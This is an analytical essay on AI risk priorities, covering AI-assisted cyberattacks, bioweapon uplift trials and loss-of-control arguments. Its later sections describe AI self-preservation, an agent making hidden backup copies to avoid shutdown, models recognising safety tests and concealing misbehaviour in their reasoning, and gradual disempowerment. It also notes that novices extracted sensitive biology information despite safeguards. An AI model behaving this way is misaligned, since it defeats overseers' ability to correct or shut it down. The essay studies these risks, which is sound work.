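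AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays that small, safeguards on the best closed models give defenders about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

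The gap may be wider for the most capable models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest leading models. Since Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend, open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match it.

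### Whether defenders gain as much

One objection is that defenders can use the same models. Anthropic made this argument when it disclosed the Chinese campaign, and said that its investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. If a company finds and fixes a flaw in its software first, no attacker can use it. There is good evidence that AI can find such flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown ones in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that AI also helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, and a bug in Java.

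An optimist could go further and argue that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so if AI helps its owners find most of them, the program may end up safer than it was before AI. The attackers' advantage would then be temporary, which fits Gates's claim that misuse is the danger "right now".

The usual reply is that patching is slower than attacking. After someone finds a flaw, a programmer has to write a fix and check that it works, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one organisation that has not installed the fix. Releasing the fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers were using language models to study patches to find the flaws they fix. They also quote Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University,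 who says that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting bugs.

Attackers can also search for unknown flaws. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that used AI agents to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. Two of its members were undergraduates. One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

Defenders also have to keep their systems running while they repair them, a constraint attackers don't face. On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP discovery. Adam Segal's *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly describes organisations that accidentally break things by fixing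 them quickly. If hurried patches cause enough trouble, some organisations will sensibly patch more slowly, which will give attackers longer to get in.

But most of the recent victims were caught through old weaknesses rather than new flaws. The British agency found attackers exploiting weaknesses such as passwords left in shared code and systems that required no password. The agency thinks the attacks have changed mainly in speed, persistence and cost, The Hacker News reports. Using AI to find a deep flaw in a browser doesn't protect a company that leaves its password exposed. The remedies are old and cheap, though, and AI can look for careless mistakes too. AISI's engineers have used leading models to check their own research platform for them.

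Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI probably depends on the victim. A large bank or software company can afford to run AI over its own systems every day and has staff to act on the results. A small firm may have nobody to do either, and AI has made small firms more worthwhile targets. Small and medium-sized companies were among the Swiss victims.

Success rates from the published cases can't show whether attackers are pulling ahead of defenders. The Chinese campaign of 2025 succeeded against a few of about thirty targets, the French-speaking activist against at least 14 of 42, and the Swiss attackers against four of five. But the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that shuts out an AI agent may never know it was there, so failed attacks may go uncounted. Better evidence would come from comparing how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws with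 how quickly organisations fix them, and from tracking total losses from year to year.

In December, Gates said that the world was heading towards relying on AI to watch for cyberattacks and protect power grids and financial systems. He added that people were wrong to imagine an off switch for such systems, because using it could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's cyber defences. If he is right, using AI to defend against misuse will also make AI harder to turn off, which gives people who fear loss of control more reason to worry.

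### Gates's forecasts so far

In October 2026, Gates forecast "a lot of negative surprises" by October 2027, mainly from cyberattacks. He did not define a surprise, so a fair test needs a standard that his forecast could fail. An attack should count only if it meets three conditions. People must have directed it, which rules out break-ins that AI agents carried out unprompted. A government, the victim or the investigators must confirm that AI did much of the work. The attack must also have done unusual harm, such as stopping a service that many people depend on or causing losses well beyond those of an ordinary attack.

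The Swiss attacks meet the first two conditions but not the third. The Italian attacks come closer, because agents broke into so many systems so quickly, but a break-in is not yet a serious loss. The Indian payments did real harm, though "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the work the AI did. Gates was right about the direction of events over the first two months, but none of these cases clearly confirms his prediction.

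Other dramatic stories should not count as evidence yet. International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) reports security expert David Kennedy's claim that AI agents stole a company's data and locked its files within 14 minutes, but nobody has verified the incident. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that someone breached an unclassified CIA system, but it was unclear who was responsible, and their account does not tie the breach to AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* may be weaker support for Gates than its headline suggests, because "linked" could cover anything from a better-written email to an agent that runs the whole attack.

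The technology failures of November 2026 do not count either. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on the 16th. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures on the 17th. *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (Nield, 2026) calls this the worst week for such outages in 13 years.

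The companies and the government found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, though many people online suspected something sinister. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix and said that AI had not caused it. AI contributed to the National Security Agency's failure only indirectly, by helping to find the flaws that the agency was patching. That failure was a side effect of defending against misuse, so it would be a mistake to count it as misuse.

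Even if a wave of cyberattacks clearly confirmed Gates's warning, it would be weak evidence of his foresight. The rise that the British agency describes began in September, before he spoke. In August more than 100 AI companies had signed an open letter warning that AI-powered attacks were about to become far more widespread and sophisticated, according to ABC News' *Tech firms, Bill Gates sound new alarm over AI dangers* (2026). A wave of cyberattacks would also not be evidence for the other half of his October claim, that loss of control is years away.

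He made his second forecast on 3 December, at an Axios conference in San Francisco. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) quotes him as saying that he "would be stunned" by any week in the next several years without "a significant cyber event that makes the news". This forecast is very safe in practice, though bold if taken literally, since a single quiet week would refute it. Gates did not say what makes an event significant or require AI to have played any part. His word "event" could even include an accidental outage, although Axios reported the forecast as one about attacks.

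A useful version of the forecast would require at least one confirmed attack every week in which AI did much of the attacker's work. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 79 reports from 2026 of AI doing attack work, or about 1.7 a week. If any such report counts, attacks already average more than one a week, though some weeks may have had none. If each attack must also stop an important service or cause very large losses, Gates's forecast would require far worse attacks than those the Swiss, Italian and British agencies described in November.

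## The case for putting misuse first: biological weapons

Nobody has publicly traced a disease outbreak to a person who used AI, whereas cyberattacks already have victims. But one successful attack with a contagious disease could kill far more people than any cyberattack has. This argument for putting misuse first therefore depends on forecasts of how bad such an attack would be and how likely it has become, just as concern about loss of control depends on forecasts of its severity and likelihood.

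### Why a small group could be enough

A bomb kills the people near it, so a group that wants more victims has to build more bombs. But a contagious disease spreads by itself, so the attacker may need to succeed only once. After that, the damage depends on the disease and on how quickly governments respond, and hardly at all on how many people were behind the attack.

Osmonbekov reports that Gates fears small groups can now use AI to make a pathogen "worse than smallpox". Gates said of AI, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing." He thinks the world used to be safer because very few people could make such a disease.

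At a Financial Times conference in November, after the CNN interview, Gates again called malicious people the most urgent risk. However, the Chinese news site Ifeng's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026) adds that he expected models getting out of control to become a serious worry in the near future, which fits poorly with "years away". In December he wrote to Congress about the danger of a "large-scale bioterrorism attack". *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said his warning was about malicious people, not machines turning against humanity.

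Some invented figures show why it matters that few people have the expertise to start a pandemic. Suppose one person in ten million would start one if they could. If 50,000 people have the skills, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of them would do it. If AI gives the same skills to 50 million people, about five of them would, even though people are no more malicious than before.

The example assumes that AI gives those 50 million people real ability, not just information, and that they are as likely to want a pandemic as the experts were. Researchers have tested the first assumption in some detail but have hardly tested the second.

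### From written tests to the laboratory

The cheapest way to study the danger is to give an AI model a written exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. The experts who took the test for comparison could look things up but could not use AI or ask colleagues. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

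That score is impressive, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody used the model to do anything. To measure uplift, researchers have to give some people an AI model and similar people only the internet, then compare how well they do.

Anthropic ran trials of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices in the trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for being short and for sometimes having only eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can change the result.

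Their own study had 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, all done on paper or on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who could program, each did a longer technical task, either with AI or without it. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

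None of these people had to make anything. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus.

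AI did not help people complete the core tasks, which was the headline measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

Other measures were more favourable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

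The range is wide because so few people finished. Forecasters had expected success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virus makers in two months, but poor evidence that AI made no difference.

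### Why models can pass the test and novices still fail

The two kinds of result are compatible because a written test measures advice about one problem at a time, while a laboratory project fails if any stage fails. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 60 per cent chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70 per cent, the overall chance roughly doubles, to about 17 per cent. But if novices succeed at one stage a tenth of the time and AI can't help with it, the overall chance cannot rise above 10 per cent, however good the advice on the other stages.

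The wording of the questions matters too. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to tell that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models on their own often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to the models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

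Many people took the trial to show that *tacit knowledge*, know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down, is what keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens that conclusion, drawing on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose components on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the others failed because they lacked manual skill.

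The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both the right and the wrong components, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made workable choices, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, the models had often given bad advice on a problem that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

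Gates says that AI crossed the biological threshold early in 2026, but the virology test, Anthropic's 2025 trial, the study by Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial all used models from 2025. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with the models he had in mind, so the evidence from trials neither confirms nor refutes him.

The newer evidence is limited and conflicting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the findings on laboratory work mixed, but cites research in which current models accurately guided a user through recreating a known virus. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

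In November the AI company Reflection reported a small trial in which novices planned how to recreate a dangerous virus, using either its new model Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial had only a few participants, one of them a marked outlier, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing the two models can show whether releasing Beam would add to any danger from Kimi K3, but it cannot show that Kimi K3 is harmless. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

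Developers have also begun to test what a model can do without a person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which GPT-6.2 had to carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms by itself. If models can do more of the work themselves, it will matter less that novices ask bad questions. But a simulation leaves out the spills, contamination and faulty equipment of a real laboratory, so success in one would not be conclusive either.

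Several of these findings involve SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The virology test's lead author works there. Other SecureBio researchers contributed to the study by Zhang and colleagues and, with the research institute RAND, produced the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. The researchers have published their methods, and nothing suggests that the results are wrong, but the results are less independent of each other than they look. Reflection has the opposite interest, since it wants to release its model.

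### "50 times" the risk of a natural pandemic

In August 2026 Tech Brew reported that Gates believed the risk of bioterrorism was about 50 times higher than the risk of a natural pandemic. This is a paraphrase, and it doesn't make clear whether "risk" means how likely an attack is or how much harm to expect from it. In his annual letter in January, as quoted by Pringle, Gates called bioterrorism with AI "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic", without giving a number.

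The figure cannot be right as a claim about probability. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. Fifty times that is 100 per cent, or a catastrophic attack every year. Gates's own estimate of the natural risk is higher. Fortune (2025) quotes him putting the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at "somewhere between 10 and 15%", or 2.6 to 4 per cent a year. Fifty times that is 130 to 200 per cent.

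The arithmetic works if we count attacks, since there can be more than one in a year. An average of 0.02 natural pandemics a year, multiplied by 50, gives an average of one attack a year. About 37 per cent of years would pass without one (e⁻¹), so a 2026 without an attack would not refute this version. Five such years in a row would come close to refuting it, because the chance of that is below 1 per cent (e⁻⁵). It is hard to believe that Gates expects a man-made pandemic every year, since he told CNN that cyberattacks would be the most dramatic problem of the next twelve months.

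The figure makes more sense if it refers to expected deaths. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 20 million people. That is 600,000 expected deaths a year, and 50 times as many is 30 million. An attack that would kill a billion people, the toll Gates mentioned in September, would need a 3 per cent chance of happening each year to match that. One that would kill 200 million would need a 15 per cent chance. An attack only as deadly as the natural pandemic would need a 150 per cent chance, so this reading works only if attacks would be much worse than COVID-19.

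In November, Gates said a biological attack involving AI could do far more damage than COVID-19, Ifeng reports. An engineered disease could be deadlier than a natural one because someone would have chosen it deliberately. But to kill around a billion people, it would have to spread despite border closures, vaccines and frightened people staying at home.

Gates may instead have been comparing attacks with natural pandemics of the same extreme severity. If a natural pandemic that deadly occurs once every 2,000 years, its probability is 0.05 per cent a year, and 50 times that is 2.5 per cent. This reading and the one about expected deaths both imply a chance of a few per cent each year that somebody kills hundreds of millions of people or more. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such attack within a decade would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). That forecast is coherent but extraordinary,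 and nothing in the uplift studies supports a number that high.

Professional forecasters expect a smaller effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, which is well above the range the first trial suggested. The likelihood of a deliberate attack might more than double, because human-caused outbreaks can include laboratory accidents, which AI help for novices would not affect much. But even a doubling is bad enough to justify a good deal of work, so Gates does not need the figure of 50 to make his case.

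### The warning from MI5

Two days after Gates spoke to CNN, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave a similar warning in his annual speech on 13 October. He said that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, as CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports. He also said that terrorists were already exploiting AI to gain attack capabilities, and he announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, according to Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

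McCallum's warning is more credible than Gates's in some ways. MI5 watches people who want to carry out attacks, so its head has information about motive that laboratory trials cannot provide. He also does not sell AI models. But security services have an incentive to stress threats because their budgets and powers depend on those threats, and the public cannot inspect the intelligence behind his speech.

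He was also more cautious than Gates, saying that AI "could" change the stakes, while Gates says it already has. Terrorists now using AI may be using it for things like planning a vehicle attack or writing propaganda, and "attack capabilities" need not be biological. The speech also did not single out AI. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists it alongside hostile states and terrorism.

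### Materials, skill and motive

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures against biological attacks are enough. It also describes an experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery program in reverse and got designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. This shows how fast AI can produce designs, but somebody would still have had to make the molecules and find out whether they worked. They were also chemicals, which do not spread from person to person, so we can learn little about pandemics from the experiment.

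An attacker advised by a chatbot would still need a laboratory. Active Site gave its participants equipment, supplies and a safe place to work, and almost all of them still failed. A real attacker would have to obtain these things without alarming suppliers, some of whom screen orders. How much this obstacle helps depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which other countries have to deter. A state also needs AI less, because it can hire experts.

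Sceptics mainly argue that misuse requires practical skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but need years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual covers. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Those skills are not rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

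The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Even without AI, more than half of the participants succeeded at one task that experts had expected to be hard for beginners, as Jia and colleagues would predict. But only about one in seventeen finished the core tasks in eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of those tasks and separated them from one another. A patient attacker could take longer than eight weeks, but would have to do the stages in order, and each mistake would use up time and supplies and increase the chance of getting caught.

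Sceptics can also use the number of biology graduates to argue that very few people want to start an epidemic, since hundreds of thousands already have the basic skills and almost none of them has tried. A pandemic is a poor weapon for most causes because the attacker cannot aim it, and it would reach the attacker's own country, supporters and family. A government that wants territory or a movement that wants recruits has little to gain from one, which leaves mainly people who want mass death for its own sake.

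The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s. It failed to cause mass casualties with them, and in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead. The cult had the motive for a biological attack, but its scientists lacked the kind of expertise that AI might now supply.

Motive is also hard to judge from a conversation with a chatbot. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons. The same experiment may serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, so such research does not prove that the scientist meant harm. But these users were scientists, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may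 gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The largest trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so a trial with biology graduates would be a better guide to what a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do with AI today.

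## The case for putting loss of control first

People who put loss of control first rarely deny that criminals already misuse AI. They argue that developers are building systems they do not know how to steer, and that people may not get a second attempt if a powerful one goes wrong. The argument has five steps: training does not guarantee that a system will have the goals its developers intend; many goals give a system reason to keep running and gain resources; a capable system may behave well only while people are testing it; AI research may move faster than attempts to correct problems; and a large enough failure may be permanent.

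The latest International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People who put loss of control first have this kind of outcome in mind, which is more drastic than an agent that misbehaves briefly before engineers delete it.

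### Training rewards behaviour

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that developers train a model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. It then learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this second stage to improve the model's reasoning, teach it to use software tools, and make it behave in ways that human raters approve of. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded.

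Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does, not by writing down the right goal and installing it. Two systems can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose one customer-service agent tries to solve people's problems and another tries to get five-star ratings. As long as solving problems earns five stars, both get the same score, so training doesn't favor the first. The two behave differently when a customer would be happier with a comforting lie. Bengio thinks this is roughly why chatbots flatter people, since raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear.

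An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate score. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to its old place.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that nobody has a guarantee about a new employee either. Today's models mostly do what people ask, and the writing they learn from contains a lot of information about what people value. Developers can also change what they reward. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that a system has more reason to cheat when it is rewarded only for finishing the task than when it is also rewarded for honestly reporting that the task is impossible.

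But developers can reward honesty only where they can recognise it, and a more capable system is better at finding the places where they can't. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues that an agent's success at its objective may itself produce behaviour that the designer did not intend. If so, extra skill would make the problem worse. Bengio expects misbehaviour to grow more severe as AI improves unless developers change how they train it, though he presents this as a hypothesis. *Alignment by Socialization* also concedes that the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 does not establish how they acquired their behaviour. It is hard to dispute that training cannot guarantee the intended behaviour, but it is much less clear how often training goes wrong and how badly.

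### Staying switched on helps with almost any goal

The danger from a system with slightly wrong goals comes from what Bengio calls *instrumental goals*, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. Without them, such a system might be no worse than a flattering chatbot. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a company's website online will fail if someone switches the agent off, so avoiding shutdown would help it do its job, even though nobody asked it to protect itself. Bengio adds that models may also learn self-preservation by imitation, because it is a common theme in human writing.

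The obvious objection is that seizing resources can be useful to an AI without being worth the trouble. An agent asked to book a hotel room would gain almost nothing from seizing a data centre, and if it tried, someone would probably notice and delete the agent.

Some invented figures show how much depends on that "probably". Suppose an agent is trained to care only about finishing a long project. It has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its operators will shut it down first, so its overall chance is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9). A hidden backup copy would survive a shutdown. If the operators have a 10 per cent chance of catching the agent making the copy, and would then delete everything, making the copy lowers its chance of finishing to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so the agent does better not to make one. But if it is skilful enough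 to be caught only 2 per cent of the time, the copy raises its chance to 88.2 per cent (0.98 × 0.9).

The agent has the same goal in both cases and behaves worse in the second only because it is better at hiding. This matters for Gates's forecast because he seems to count on AI being too weak to escape, and weakness can make a badly trained system look well behaved. The argument has limits, though, because the backup gains the agent less than three percentage points, and even a modest aversion to breaking rules would outweigh that gain. An agent that refused to make hidden copies whatever the odds would also be safe in this respect at any level of skill.

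### Passing the tests

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that alignment training, the stage meant to make a model behave acceptably, can't produce that kind of refusal. It distinguishes a rule that limits which actions a system will consider from a rule that only attaches a penalty to some of them. A delivery firm that treats parking fines as a business expense will park illegally whenever the time saved is worth more than the fine, while a driver who would never block a fire station doesn't weigh the benefits of doing so. The paper argues that training selects for conditional compliance, because evaluators can penalise only the violations they notice. A system that behaves well whenever someone might be looking can score as highly as one that always behaves well. If such a system weighs the penalty against the gain, it will also break the rule in full view when the gain is large enough.

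Before releasing a model, developers test it in situations where it could cheat, lie or evade supervision. According to the International AI Safety Report, models now regularly identify such prompts as tests. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently once it is released.

Critics complain that nothing could refute this suspicion if bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence of misalignment and good behaviour counts as evidence that the model is hiding it. Developers can disguise their tests, read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and examine its internal workings. They have caught a good deal of misbehaviour this way so far.

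Safety tests catch the systems that hide misbehaviour badly, and nobody knows how many they miss. *Alignment by Socialization* cites an experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour that showed in a model's written reasoning. Under strong enough penalties, the model kept misbehaving but concealed it. The critics are right that good conduct is not evidence of deceit, but it is weaker evidence of safety when the model can recognise the test. This claim can be checked, because it implies that some models will behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

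### Less time to fix mistakes

Developers could manage these problems if they had time to find and fix each flaw before building a stronger model. But AI now does part of the research that produces new AI, which could shorten the time they have. If researchers need two years to learn why models cheat and how to train them out of it, and a new generation of models appears every year, the fix arrives two generations late. If AI assistance shortens that interval to three months but the research still takes two years, the fix arrives eight generations late and may no longer work.

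One reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. If both kinds of research go four times as fast, the remedy is still only two generations late. Limited computing power and slow experiments may also keep AI from speeding up research as much as its developers hope.

Safety research may not speed up as much as capabilities research, though, because its progress is harder to check. Programming tests can show whether a new training method has made a model better at programming, but a model that seems honest after a new safety method may only have become harder to catch. Developers who hand safety research to AI also have to rely on systems they don't yet know they can trust. The speed-up is therefore most dangerous if the earlier steps of the argument are right. A company could avoid the problem by putting most of its AI researchers to work on safety, or by waiting, but it may fear that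 a competitor will do neither.

### Sudden defeat

After a bridge collapses, engineers can often work out why and build the next one differently. They could not do this after an AI failure that killed everyone or left a hostile system in charge.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the most extreme version of the argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They expect that *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people, would develop its own goals that conflict with ours if it were built with anything like current methods. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they think losing control of such a system is the default outcome. They say it would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs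 defeat the best human players.

Chess exaggerates the advantage a machine would have in a real conflict, because both players start with equal forces and nothing outside the board matters. In a real conflict, people would start with the power stations, the chip factories and nearly all the world's physical labour. A chess program that starts without its queen and rooks can lose to a decent club player. Smaller failures would also probably come before a fatal one and give people a chance to react.

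Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI system able to plan would not start a fight it expected to lose. It could wait while companies gave it more servers, money and access, until people no longer had the advantage. But waiting is also risky, since the system's developer may replace it with a newer one that pursues something else. Some misaligned systems would therefore have reason to act early, while people could still stop them. This makes a warning more likely, although people might not act on it.

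The book's title is also much more confident than its argument justifies. If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is only about 17 per cent. Being 95 per cent sure of the conclusion requires being about 99 per cent sure of each step. A 17 per cent chance of losing control for good is still a reason for great alarm, so people can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty and still share most of their concern. Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the total risk, because there may be other routes to the same outcome, including one in which no AI system rebels.

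### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control by handing over one decision at a time. It argues that economies, governments and cultures now serve human needs fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. The second reason may be more important, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

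In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and people earn most of their money by doing work that companies need. If AI does that work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them. Competition also pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, as in the earlier example of a structural risk.

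People might enjoy the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified projection in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task. In the milder outcome, which they call *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps on state payments or investments, but have less and less say in how the economy is run. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

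Voters could try to stop this, but a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it does not need. Companies that gain from replacing workers can also spend some of the profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

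Past automation has not ended this way. People who stopped weaving or washing clothes by hand found other work, and most of their descendants became richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, so people could move to other ones, but AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work.

The argument depends on whether people can keep power once nobody needs their labour. The example of pensioners suggests that they can. Most do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote, and the law protects their savings. If AI did all the work, elections and property rights might protect everyone else in the same way. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who have reasons to protect them, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how long those protections would last if machines also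 did the enforcing.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI keeps progressing uninterrupted while people lose power. Chip factories and data centres need steady electricity, foreign trade and a fair amount of political order, and mass poverty would threaten all of these. An economic collapse might therefore stop AI before it finished displacing people. This is a good objection to absolute disempowerment, but it is weaker against relative disempowerment, because people may still be comfortable and so have less reason to revolt.

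### Neither bad people nor AI out of control

Like other structural risks, gradual disempowerment fits neither of Gates's categories, because it can happen without malicious people or a disobedient AI system. Filters that block harmful requests would not prevent it, because no single request has to be harmful. Training each system to do what its developer intends would not be enough either, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, because competition might lead the developers and owners themselves to replace people with AI. The International AI Safety Report calls cases like this *passive* loss of control and focuses on the *active* kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control.

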